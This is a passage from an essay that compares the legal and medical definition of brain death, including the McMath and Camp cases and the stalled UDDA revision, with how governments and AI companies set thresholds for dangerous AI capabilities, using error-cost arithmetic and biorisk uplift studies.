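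Her family also reported that she sometimes moved a hand or finger when they asked. Shewmon studied 48 of their videos and found that she moved more often after a command than at other times, and that she usually moved the body part the speaker had named. Shewmon and Noriko Salamon concluded in *The Extraordinary Case of Jahi McMath* (2021) that the diagnosis had been a false positive, even though the doctors had followed the guidelines and had four flat EEGs and a blood flow scan to support it.

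The best physical evidence for this conclusion is an MRI scan from September 2014. When a body survives long after brain death, scans usually show that the brain has liquefied. McMath's brain was badly damaged, especially in the brainstem, but much of its structure remained. Shewmon inferred that enough blood had always reached it to keep many cells alive, but too little for them to work or for the 2013 scan to detect. This would explain the MRI, but living brain tissue isn't necessarily capable of consciousness. An EEG from the same hospital visit as the MRI was flat. When Shewmon examined McMath that December, she did not respond, had no brainstem reflexes and did not breathe during 20 seconds off the ventilator. Her mother said McMath responded only about three times a week.

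Zisfein, in *A Few Words on the Saga of Jahi McMath*, answers that the original diagnosis fully met published standards and that no later neurological examination showed evidence of life. Ariane Lewis, another neurologist, wanted reputable examiners to repeat the formal tests, but McMath died before anyone did. *When does life end?* treats McMath's case as the one contested case in which consciousness may have returned after a diagnosis of brain death. The videos are weak evidence without an independent examination, since the family chose when to record. The MRI is harder to dismiss and gives good reason to doubt that a blood flow scan can rule out every trace of circulation.

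The definition also affected how much money was at stake. McMath's family sued for malpractice, and California capped some damages at $250,000. If she was dead, her family could recover little more than that. If she was alive, they could also claim the cost of lifelong care. The family had objected to the declaration of death long before they sued for damages, so the money at stake doesn't make their beliefs insincere.

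### New Jersey's exemption and Japan's opt-in

According to FindLaw's *New Jersey Statutes Title 26. Health and Vital Statistics 26 § 6A-5*, New Jersey's 1991 law bars doctors from declaring brain death if they have reason to believe that doing so "would violate the personal religious beliefs of the individual". They can learn of those beliefs from medical records, the family or anyone else who knows the patient well. They must then wait to declare death until breathing and circulation have stopped. Insurers may not refuse to pay for care because of such beliefs. But the exemption doesn't cover an atheist who thinks a person with a beating heart is alive.

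Other American states offer less. Lewis writes in Scientific American's *The Legal Definition of Death Needs to Be Clearer* that California and New York require "reasonable accommodation" of objections but are vague about what this means. Illinois requires doctors to consider religious beliefs when determining the time of death. Most states give no guidance, so the outcome can depend on which state the hospital is in. The Texas Tribune's *The hospital says she's brain-dead. Her parents say she's alive* (2018) describes Payton Summons, a nine-year-old with cancer in Fort Worth, whose parents would have had more control over her ventilator in Oklahoma, 100 miles away.

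Japan's Organ Transplant Law of 1997 allowed doctors to declare brain death only if the patient had agreed in writing both to donate organs and to be diagnosed as brain dead, and the family did not object. By default, a patient was legally alive until the heart stopped. The rule gave strong protection to people who doubted brain death, but Japan had fewer than 100 brain-dead donors in nearly 13 years. Since 2010, relatives have been able to consent for a patient who left no objection, and children can be donors too. But a legal declaration of brain death still depends on donation. Connecticut's old law had the same weakness, which left Melanie Bacchiochi on a respirator because she was not a donor.

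### The argument for choice

In January 2014 the philosopher Robert Veatch argued in an opinion article for CNN that McMath's parents should decide whether she was dead. Doctors can show that a brain has stopped working, but in his view whether the patient has therefore died depends on beliefs about what a person is, which no test can settle. If he is right, a state that lets citizens disagree about religion has little reason to impose one answer to this question.

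The Petrie-Flom Center's *Redefining Death in the Law* (2018) describes a proposal that Veatch developed with Lainie Friedman Ross. The law would set a default definition of death, and patients, or relatives deciding for them, could choose a different one from a list of plausible alternatives. Restricting the choice to that list would prevent a family from declaring a conscious patient dead or keeping a decaying body in intensive care.

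The Los Angeles Times editorial *Blurring the line between life and death* (2014) objected that the courts' delays in the McMath case suggested that families might be better than doctors at deciding when a patient is dead. The objection only partly applies to Veatch's view, because he wanted families to choose the definition and doctors to apply it. But families don't always keep the two apart. McMath's relatives first rejected the standard and later also disputed the diagnosis.

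Relatives also often have to guess what the patient would have wanted. A 13-year-old girl, for example, is unlikely to have written down her views on brain death. Letting relatives decide is riskier if the alternatives include the higher-brain criterion, because they could then choose a definition under which a patient in a vegetative state was already dead, and some of them might inherit. A legislature could reduce this risk by letting relatives choose only a *later* point of death than the default, as New Jersey does. Patients who held the higher-brain view would then have to put it in writing themselves.

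British courts have been less willing to accommodate objections. In 2015 the High Court allowed doctors to withdraw ventilation from a young boy over his family's religious objections. *Re A (A Child) and the United Kingdom Code of Practice* contrasts this with the arrangement that let McMath leave California, and discusses whether a secular definition should override religious values in a pluralistic society. New Jersey's experience suggests that an exemption is at least workable, since hospitals there still declare brain death and surgeons still transplant organs after 35 years.

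### One law, hundreds of hospital policies

Much of the variety in the United States is unrelated to patients' beliefs. In 2016 David Greer and colleagues published an audit of hospital policies on brain death from across the country. They collected 508 policies and could analyse 492. They compared each with the American Academy of Neurology's 2010 guideline on who may make the determination, what doctors must rule out first, the bedside examination, the breathing test and any further tests.

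The policies differed in all five areas. About a third required expertise in neurology or neurosurgery, while 150 did not specify who could make the determination. Only 56 per cent required doctors to rule out low blood pressure, and about 79 per cent of those with usable data required them to rule out low body temperature. Either condition can make a brain seem less active than it is. A patient could therefore get a more careful examination in one hospital than in another nearby.

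A hospital's written policy doesn't show what its doctors do, since a careful neurologist will check the blood pressure even if the policy doesn't require it. But a review of the charts of 226 organ donors at Midwestern hospitals in 2011 found complete documentation for only about 45 per cent, though some doctors may have done a test without recording it. In 2017 Greer's group reported that policies at leading neurological hospitals had moved closer to the guideline between 2006 and 2015, though differences remained. All of these studies predate the single guideline of 2023, so they can't show how well hospitals follow it.

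Veatch's argument doesn't support this kind of variety. A policy that omits blood pressure doesn't help a patient with unusual beliefs, and few families know which policy their hospital has.

In 2020 the World Brain Death Project, which Greer also led, published minimum standards for use worldwide. Doctors must know the cause of the injury and rule out anything that could mimic brain death. The body must be at 36°C or above, nearly four degrees warmer than the Harvard committee required. The patient must be in a coma, have no brainstem reflexes and make no attempt to breathe when blood carbon dioxide reaches at least 60 millimetres of mercury, about one and a half times the normal level. One full examination is enough for an adult, but children need two. Countries can add requirements and keep either the whole-brain or the brainstem criterion. The standards are only recommendations, but a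 hospital that adopted them would have to correct most of the omissions that Greer's audit found.

### What people think brain death means

People may understand the law differently even where it is uniform. In 2004 Laura Siminoff and colleagues reported a survey of 1,351 people in Ohio. Nearly all had heard of brain death, but only about a third believed that a brain-dead person was legally dead. The interviewers also described three patients without naming their conditions. About 86 per cent of respondents called the brain-dead patient dead, but 57 per cent also called the patient in a coma dead, and 34 per cent called the patient in a vegetative state dead, though both are legally alive.

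Stuart Youngner and colleagues had found similar confusion among professionals in 1989. Of 195 doctors and nurses likely to deal with organ donors, only 35 per cent correctly identified the legal and medical criteria for death. Both surveys are old, and training has probably improved since. They are still a problem for Veatch's proposal, because a person who thinks brain death is a kind of coma can't make an informed choice between definitions. They are as much a problem for its opponents, because decades of nearly uniform laws had not made the standard clear to the people it applied to.

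### How the revision of the UDDA failed

In 2021 the Uniform Law Commission set up a committee to revise the Uniform Determination of Death Act (UDDA). The committee had to consider whether "irreversible" should become "permanent", whether a working hypothalamus should prevent a declaration of death, and whether the law should specify which medical standards count. It also had to decide whether doctors needed a family's consent for testing and what hospitals should do if a family objected. More than 100 observers took part, including representatives of medical societies, organ procurement organisations and advocacy groups.

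By June 2023 the committee had a draft with two options:

| | Option 1 | Option 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Circulation and breathing | Irreversible loss of both functions | Permanent loss of both functions |
| Brain | Irreversible loss of all functions of the entire brain, including the brainstem | Permanent coma, loss of spontaneous breathing and loss of brainstem reflexes |

Option 1 kept the substance of the 1980 text. Option 2 described what doctors test for, and a patient whose hypothalamus still worked could be legally dead under it. It would also have brought the law closer to how organs are donated after the heart stops, since surgeons rely on nobody restarting the donor's circulation.

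Three further sections were optional. One gave relatives a reasonable time to gather at the bedside before a hospital turned off the machines. Another required the hospital to make a reasonable effort to notify the family before testing began. The third let patients refuse a determination of brain death, for any reason, as long as the hospital learned of the objection before the evaluation started. If the final act had kept both options and let states choose among the extra sections, legislatures could have enacted 16 different versions of the uniform law (2 × 2 × 2 × 2).

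Many doctors disliked Option 1 because it kept the mismatch between the law and the tests. Lewis says most of her medical colleagues who sent comments wanted the law to follow clinical practice. The US Catholic bishops' conference opposed the approach in Option 2 because it would accept the failure of only part of the brain. Shewmon and other critics of the current tests also objected to weakening the law to fit the tests. The draft could not satisfy both sides, because the first group wanted to change the criterion and the second wanted to change the tests or leave the law alone.

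The commission paused the work indefinitely in the autumn of 2023. According to Lewis, it feared that states would not widely adopt any revision. Thumma and colleagues, who led the committee, also wanted time to see how doctors and courts would respond to changes in medical standards. In 1980 the rival organisations had agreed on the policy and needed only common wording, but this time they disagreed about the policy itself. Lewis now thinks the issue may need a national solution, though Congress would face the same disagreement.

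### A lawsuit over the testing itself

The revision would have given states guidance on how to handle a family that refused testing. In 2026 a Texas court had to deal with such a refusal without it.

On 25 May relatives pulled two-year-old Annelise Camp from a hotel swimming pool. Her heartbeat returned after about an hour, and doctors at Texas Children's Hospital put her on a ventilator. Two days later a neurologist found no brainstem reflexes, and five days of EEG monitoring showed no definite brain activity. The doctors recommended formal testing for brain death. Her parents, Joy and Johnston Camp, sued on 28 May, saying that the testing conflicted with their religious beliefs and that she needed more time to recover. They hoped hospitals would have to continue life support if nobody could determine that she was brain-dead (Ma, 2026, *Houston area girl at center of brain death testing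 debate has died*).

Texas Children's Hospital's *Defendants' Traditional Motion for Summary Judgment and Request for Oral Hearing* (2026) gives the hospital's account of what followed. The judge barred testing on 29 May. The two sides then agreed to let it begin on 5 June, but ten hours before it was due, the parents asked for more time and the judge suspended the agreement. On 11 June the court gave them up to two weeks to find another hospital, after which the doctors could use their own judgement, including on whether to test. By then the hospital had contacted at least 36 facilities. All but one had refused to take her, and that one would not consider her without the results of the tests her parents opposed.

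A Louisiana hospital accepted her on 24 June, a day before the two weeks ran out. She later returned to a Texas hospital, and she died on 3 August after staff removed her breathing tube. Ma reports that their reason is unclear. Texas Children's Hospital never completed the tests. On 14 August it asked the court to dismiss the case as moot, because there was no longer a patient to test or treat. A dismissal on that ground would not settle whether Texas parents can refuse testing. According to The Texas Tribune's *Texas family fights for the right to deny brain death testing* (2026), Texas courts do not appear to have previously ruled on whether the tests are legal, and state law does not provide for religious objections.

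John Seago, the president of Texas Right to Life, told The Texas Tribune that brain death is "a shortcut to deprive individuals of the right to life". David Magnus, a bioethicist at Stanford, replied that a right to refuse would fill intensive care beds with patients who cannot recover and reduce the supply of organs. He also said in MDLinx's *A family blocked brain death testing. What happens next?* that he worried about where such refusals might lead.

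The shortage of beds would probably be small if few families refused testing. The United States has fewer than 15,000 cases of brain death a year. Suppose 5 per cent of families refused and each patient's heart stopped after about eight days, the average survival in the 2024 review of earlier cases. Those 750 patients would spend 6,000 days in intensive care, filling roughly 16 beds nationwide at any one time. A few patients like McMath would raise the total, and even one could badly affect a small children's unit. The effect on transplants could be more serious, because one donor can supply organs to several people, although families who refuse testing on religious grounds might not have agreed to donation anyway.

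A right to refuse testing would also need a definition of "testing". The neurologist had already checked Annelise's brainstem reflexes as part of her ordinary care. Letting parents forbid those checks would deprive doctors of information they need for treatment, but if the checks went ahead, doctors would already know most of what they need to tell whether a patient is brain dead. The breathing test is easier to separate from ordinary care, and the case for asking consent is stronger because the test raises carbon dioxide, which can harm an injured brain. *Informed consent for the diagnosis of brain death* asks what would have happened if doctors had first fully informed McMath's family and asked for consent. Some families would refuse, but others might be more willing to trust the result.

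### Who may overrule the states on AI

A patient is in one hospital at a time, so California and New Jersey can define death differently without much effect on patients elsewhere. An AI company usually offers the same model to customers in many places at once. It may therefore have to comply with laws in the European Union, California and, from January 2027, New York that use different definitions of the models they regulate.

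Companies have asked for a single national rule, but Congress has not agreed on one. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. That December President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order can't repeal a state statute, so California's law remains in force unless a court or Congress overrides it. The FRONTIER Act, which would override much of the state legislation, is still before a House committee.

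Congress could instead set a minimum, called a floor, and let states go further, as the World Brain Death Project did for countries. A ceiling, which states may not exceed, saves companies from following dozens of different reporting rules, but it would also apply any mistake in the federal definition nationwide. If better training methods produced dangerous models below the 10^26 line, a floor would let California lower its own threshold. Under a ceiling like the FRONTIER Act's, a state could do little until Congress acted, and outdated wording can last a long time in a uniform text, as "irreversible" has in the UDDA.

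A ceiling is easier to justify when a company cannot obey one state's rules without breaking another's. So far, the states' rules mostly overlap. A company that writes one detailed safety framework can probably satisfy both California and New York, because their laws use almost the same definition of catastrophic risk. The differences mainly add legal costs, which a developer with more than $500 million in revenue can afford.

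### Thresholds that differ between companies

The developers' thresholds vary more than the state laws do. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic both had a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. A model reached OpenAI's High level if its effect was like giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. A model that assisted very well but needed constant direction might meet OpenAI's definition but not Anthropic's, which required a model to do an entry-level researcher's whole job.

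Some variety is useful while nobody knows which threshold is best. If one company's tests miss an ability that another's detect, both can learn from the comparison. Hospitals with different brain death policies could in theory have learned from one another too, but many of the differences Greer's audit found were simply omissions.

Competition makes the companies' differences more worrying, since one company's weak rules can lead another to relax its own. Under its April 2025 framework, OpenAI could relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the decision publicly and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. This is reasonable if caution by one company no longer prevents the harm. But if several companies had such a clause, the least careful developer could lead them all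 to lower their standards. A hospital has no similar reason to relax its brain death tests when another hospital's are lax.

### When one permissive rule is enough

Veatch's case for choice is strongest when the person who chooses bears most of the consequences. Winkfield's decision mainly affected her daughter, herself and whoever paid for the care. But a state that permits a dangerous model exposes people in other states to a risk they never agreed to. If someone in Nevada used the model to attack a hospital's computers in Ohio, a stricter definition in Ohio would not protect the patients.

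How much a difference between laws matters depends on whether a developer needs everyone's approval or only one government's. Suppose three governments assess the same dangerous model, and each has an independent 20 per cent chance of wrongly clearing it. If the company must satisfy all three before it releases the model anywhere, the chance that the model gets out is

*0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008*

or less than 1 per cent. If approval from any one of them is enough, the chance is

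*1 − (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8) = 0.488*

or about 49 per cent. Requiring everyone's approval also has a price. If each government wrongly blocks a harmless model 10 per cent of the time, about 27 per cent of harmless models would fail somewhere. Real governments would probably read the same test reports and make some of the same mistakes, so the difference between the two arrangements would be smaller in practice.

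A model that runs on the company's own servers is closer to the first case if the company wants customers in every large market and doesn't want to maintain several versions. The strictest rule then tends to apply everywhere. The company can also keep the model out of one market, as Meta did in 2024 when it withheld some models from the European Union because of regulatory uncertainty. People in that market would avoid some risks from using the model, but someone elsewhere could still use it to attack them.

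Publishing a model's weights is closer to the second case. Once the weights are online, people in any country can copy them, and a government that objects can't recall the copies. Governments can therefore tolerate different formats and deadlines for incident reports much more easily than different rules on which weights a company may publish.

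## How far a dangerous AI capability resembles a death

Publishing a dangerous model's weights is as hard to undo as taking the heart of a living patient. But the surgeon makes that mistake because death was declared too early, while a government allows the release because it failed to declare the model dangerous in time. This difference limits what AI rule-makers can learn from the history of brain death. Nobody appears to have published a long comparison of the two subjects, so this one is an argument based on separate medical and AI sources.

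### The cost of each mistake

Suppose doctors or regulators must decide whether to declare that a patient is dead or that a model is dangerous. Let *p* be the probability that the declaration would be true, *F* the cost of a false declaration and *M* the cost of a missed one. A declaration is false with probability 1 − p, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × F. The expected cost of not declaring is p × M. Declaring is the better choice when

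*(1 − p) × F < p × M*

which is the same as

*p > F ÷ (F + M)*

Let p be the probability that a patient is dead or a capability is dangerous, F the harm from a false declaration, and M the harm from a missed one. If F and M are equal, p only has to exceed 0.5 to justify a declaration. But a false declaration of death could end the life of someone who might have recovered, while a missed one usually means more time in intensive care and perhaps the loss of usable organs. If F is a thousand times M, p must exceed 1,000 ÷ 1,001, or about 0.999. Some people think the imbalance is reversed for catastrophic AI capabilities, because needless safeguards waste time and money, while a missed danger could kill a great many people. If M is a thousand times F, a probability of 0.001 is enough. These ratios are only illustrations, since nobody has measured either.

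The philosopher Douglas Walton reached a similar view of death without the arithmetic. In *Death and Dying in Medicine* he appealed to tutiorism, the principle that people who are uncertain should take the safest course. He opposed treating patients in a persistent vegetative state as dead because doctors could not be certain that none of them would wake. He knew of no patient who had woken after a properly certified diagnosis of whole-brain death. The same principle favours treating an AI model as dangerous when people are unsure whether it is, provided that restricting it really is the safe course.

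The result of applying the rule also depends on what doctors are declaring. In the 2024 review of 1,610 brain-dead patients, one newborn recovered fully. If that rate is representative, a patient who meets the tests for brain death has a probability of about 0.9994 of never recovering, just above the illustrative 0.999. But the Uniform Determination of Death Act requires the loss of all brain functions, and the probability of that is at most about 0.5 to 0.75, based on the studies of the hypothalamus. Doctors who declare death anyway are in effect treating a mistaken declaration as much less serious when the only surviving function is hormone control.

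Someone also has to decide which losses count. If a doctor counted the deaths of three people waiting for organs as a loss from delay, M would be three lives and F one, and a probability just over 0.25 that the patient was dead would justify a declaration. The dead donor rule exists partly to forbid that trade. An AI company could count its lost profits in F and then demand much stronger evidence of danger before accepting any restriction.

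### If needless restriction is expensive too

*Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, by the research organisation GovAI, gives a rough value for M. It estimates that in one scenario AI might raise the yearly probability of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker from 0.15 to 1.0 per cent. That amounts to 12,000 more expected deaths a year, which it values at about $100 billion. Six subject experts and five superforecasters (people with strong forecasting records) gave similar middle estimates, but all the forecasts were very uncertain.

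If a restriction would prevent all of that harm, the probability needed to justify it depends on what the restriction would cost if the model turned out to be harmless:

| Yearly cost of needless restriction | Probability of danger needed |
|---|---|
| $100 million | 0.1 per cent |
| $1 billion | 1 per cent |
| $10 billion | 9 per cent |
| $100 billion | 50 per cent |

People who expect AI to bring large benefits would choose one of the lower rows. If a model could help researchers find a cure a year sooner, the patients who died during that year would belong in F. OpenAI saw early signs that GPT-5 could support scientific reasoning and worked with a biosecurity start-up to test how well it could improve laboratory experiments. Restrictions can also apply far more widely than they should. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, complained that a "(sometimes comically) broad range" of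 biology questions made Anthropic's system switch to a weaker model.

Others doubt the evidence of danger. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) reviewed the literature to see whether it justified the attention and resources governments and companies were giving AI biorisk.

Such doubts matter when the threshold is very low. Suppose 1,000 models each have a 0.2 per cent chance of being dangerous. Restricting all of them would catch about two dangerous models and needlessly restrict about 998 others. If a missed danger does a thousand times as much harm as a needless restriction, this is worthwhile, because it prevents as much harm as 2,000 needless restrictions would cause. If a missed danger does only a hundred times as much harm, the benefit equals the harm of just 200 needless restrictions, so restricting every model does more harm than good.

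### Safeguards without proof of danger

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3, a stricter set of safeguards than it had used for any earlier model, though it had not determined that the model needed them. Its policy tied these safeguards to the threshold for help with weapons of mass destruction. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that Opus 4 did clearly better than an earlier model on tasks related to such weapons, and that some outside testers found it different in kind from anything they had tested before. The company concluded that it "could not rule out the need" for the stricter level.

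Anthropic's policy required it to apply the higher level of safeguards unless it had determined that a model was sufficiently far below the threshold. The company also wanted to practise using the safeguards before they became essential, and it kept the option to remove them if further tests showed that the model was below the threshold.

OpenAI made a similar decision in July about ChatGPT agent, which could browse the web and carry out tasks for a user. It rated the agent High for biological and chemical risk, although it had no "definitive evidence" that the agent could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. Earlier models had already been close to the threshold, and OpenAI reasoned that several small improvements could together take a model past it. Outside experts thought the agent could reduce days of research to minutes, but they also found errors that could set a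 semi-experienced user back by months. An OpenAI researcher said that a release without safeguards would have been "deeply irresponsible" (Fortune, 2025). OpenAI gave GPT-5 the same precautionary rating in August.

Neither company published a calculation of costs, but the error-cost rule helps explain what they did. Suppose evaluators begin with a 10 per cent suspicion that a new model is dangerous. Their tests miss one in five dangerous models and correctly clear nine in ten harmless ones. If the tests clear this model, the probability that it is dangerous falls to

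*(0.1 × 0.2) ÷ (0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.9) ≈ 0.024*

or 2.4 per cent. This is reassuring, but it is still 24 times the illustrative threshold of 0.001. To get below that threshold, the tests would have to miss fewer than about one dangerous model in 120. A company that sets its threshold this low will therefore apply safeguards to many models that have passed its tests.

The fairly low cost of the safeguards also matters. Anthropic mainly added filters that blocked a narrow range of information about weapons. The filters used some extra computing power and occasionally blocked legitimate questions, but the company could switch them off again. If M is $100 billion and the filters cost $1 billion a year, a 2.4 per cent chance of danger is enough to justify them. If withholding the model would cost $50 billion and prevent the same harm, the probability would have to exceed 33 per cent.

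The nonprofit NTI, which works on nuclear and biological threats, praised OpenAI's rating in *Risky Business* as an example for other developers. *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, points out a weakness in such precautions. When a threshold is high and the evidence uncertain, companies tend to conclude that a model has not crossed it. They may still add safeguards, but no advance commitment obliges them to.

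Lawmakers could turn the precaution into a duty by requiring safeguards unless the developer shows that its model is well below the threshold. This would be a milder form of the reversed burden of proof that some campaigners want for AGI, since a developer that failed to show this would have to add filters rather than abandon the model. The burden of proof for death is the opposite, because doctors treat a patient as alive until they have shown otherwise.

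### What researchers found afterwards

The best later evidence about the models of 2025 comes from a randomised trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). It gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt tasks that modelled the production of a virus. About half could use only the internet, and the others could also use the leading models of the time, including Opus 4, without the safety filters.

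Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 per cent) completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). Chance could easily explain the difference. Hong and colleagues combined the results of all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. People with AI also tended to get further through the steps, even when they did not finish. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

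AI helped much more with work on a computer. Zhang, Knight and colleagues found in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) that AI raised novices' accuracy from about 5 per cent to over 17 per cent. METR (2026) notes that OpenAI's o3 had already outscored 94 per cent of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. Such scores were poor predictors of what a beginner could do in a laboratory.

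The trial suggests that the models of mid-2025 gave most novices only modest help, so the safeguards may not have been necessary then. But so few people finished that the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Hong and colleagues also warn against using the result as a worst-case estimate. Even if Opus 4 was below the threshold, Anthropic could reasonably have applied the safeguards in May 2025, because the error-cost rule depends on what people know when they decide.

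Anthropic's doubts about later models lasted for about a year. In April 2026 it still found it "hard to be confident" whether Claude Mythos Preview passed the lower of two thresholds, which concerns help with known chemical and biological weapons. By September it judged, with some uncertainty, that Mythos 5.1 could give such help. It placed that model below the higher threshold, which concerns novel weapons. It had also placed Mythos 5 below the higher threshold in June, but called this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. Anthropic had therefore been using and improving its safeguards for more than a year before it was fairly sure that a model needed them.

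### Abilities that appear after the test

Death is irreversible, but a model that evaluators correctly judge to be harmless in March may be dangerous by June. OpenAI described its test results for ChatGPT agent as a "lower bound", because better prompts, further training or extra software might bring out abilities that the tests had missed. Developers also build new products on models they have already tested. OpenAI (2026) released GPT-6 Astra with a safety report, and on 29 September added an appendix to the report about "dots", always-on agents that run on the same model.

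A death certificate is therefore a poor pattern for certifying that a model is safe. A better medical comparison is the finding that a patient is still alive, which nobody treats as permanent. Doctors examine the patient again when something changes, and a law could likewise make a model's clearance lapse when its developer trains it further or connects it to new tools. The Harvard committee required a second examination to confirm that the patient's condition had not changed. That requirement is still a useful lesson for AI evaluators, though they would repeat their tests because the model or its tools had probably changed.

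Repeating the tests doesn't help once a company has published a model's weights, because other people can then add tools or training without telling anyone. A regulator would have to allow for such improvements before publication. For example, if a model scores 65 and evaluators expect a year of better tools to add 15 points, the regulator should treat its score as 80, which would put it over a danger line of 75.

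### Examiners without a profession

A doctor who declares death has a licence to lose and uses an examination that other doctors would recognise. AI evaluators have no licensing body, and they must rely more on judgement as models become too capable for the objective tests. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic relied partly on its own staff's reports, which it called "inherently subjective".

In the laboratory trial, expert opinion was a poor substitute for measurement. Specialists and superforecasters predicted that 27 per cent of the people with AI and 12 per cent of those without it would complete the core tasks. They overestimated the first group's success by a factor of five and expected a large benefit from AI that did not appear. The Frontier Model Forum reports an emerging consensus among AI companies on a core biosafety threshold, but these companies would bear the cost of a stricter one.

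The phrase "accepted medical standards" would therefore work badly in an AI law, but AI evaluators could more easily adopt doctors' habit of checking their tests against outcomes. They can't wait for an epidemic to find out whether a test works, but they can check it against harmless laboratory work, as Hong and colleagues did. Such checks are slow. Their trial ended in August 2025 and its results appeared in February 2026, by which time companies had newer models.

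### What the line is for

The dead donor rule gives the line between life and death a fixed purpose, though the line has other uses, such as settling an inheritance. People who disagree about what death is can still test any proposed definition by asking whether they would let surgeons remove a heart at that point. Defining "dangerous" has no comparable fixed purpose. Anthropic's scaling policy uses "catastrophic" for the most severe harms, such as threats to human existence, but in its legal compliance framework the term includes incidents with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage.

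Without an agreed purpose, even careful wording can be hard to apply. Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons refers to "significant help" for groups such as expert-backed teams. In April 2026 the company acknowledged that a very literal reading already covered Mythos Preview and many other models, because they made such teams more productive in general. It chose a narrower reading that matched the risks it had in mind, and said it would probably revise the text. That was sensible, but a regulator worried about smaller attacks could reasonably have read the same words more broadly.

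Crossing a capability threshold does not necessarily trigger a prohibition either. A model reaches OpenAI's Critical level for cyberattacks if, without human help, it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal. GPT-6 Astra reached this level, and OpenAI released it widely with safeguards. The dead donor rule, by contrast, forbids surgeons to take a living patient's heart, whatever the safeguards.

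Capron and Kass's advice to use one definition for every legal purpose therefore suits AI badly. Their other suggestion, to give a separate status its own name when a different purpose needs one, suits it much better. A law could, for example, define models that are "too dangerous to publish" and forbid only the release of their weights. Lawmakers could then begin to estimate F and M. They cannot estimate them for "dangerous" alone, because the harm from a false declaration depends on what the declaration forbids.
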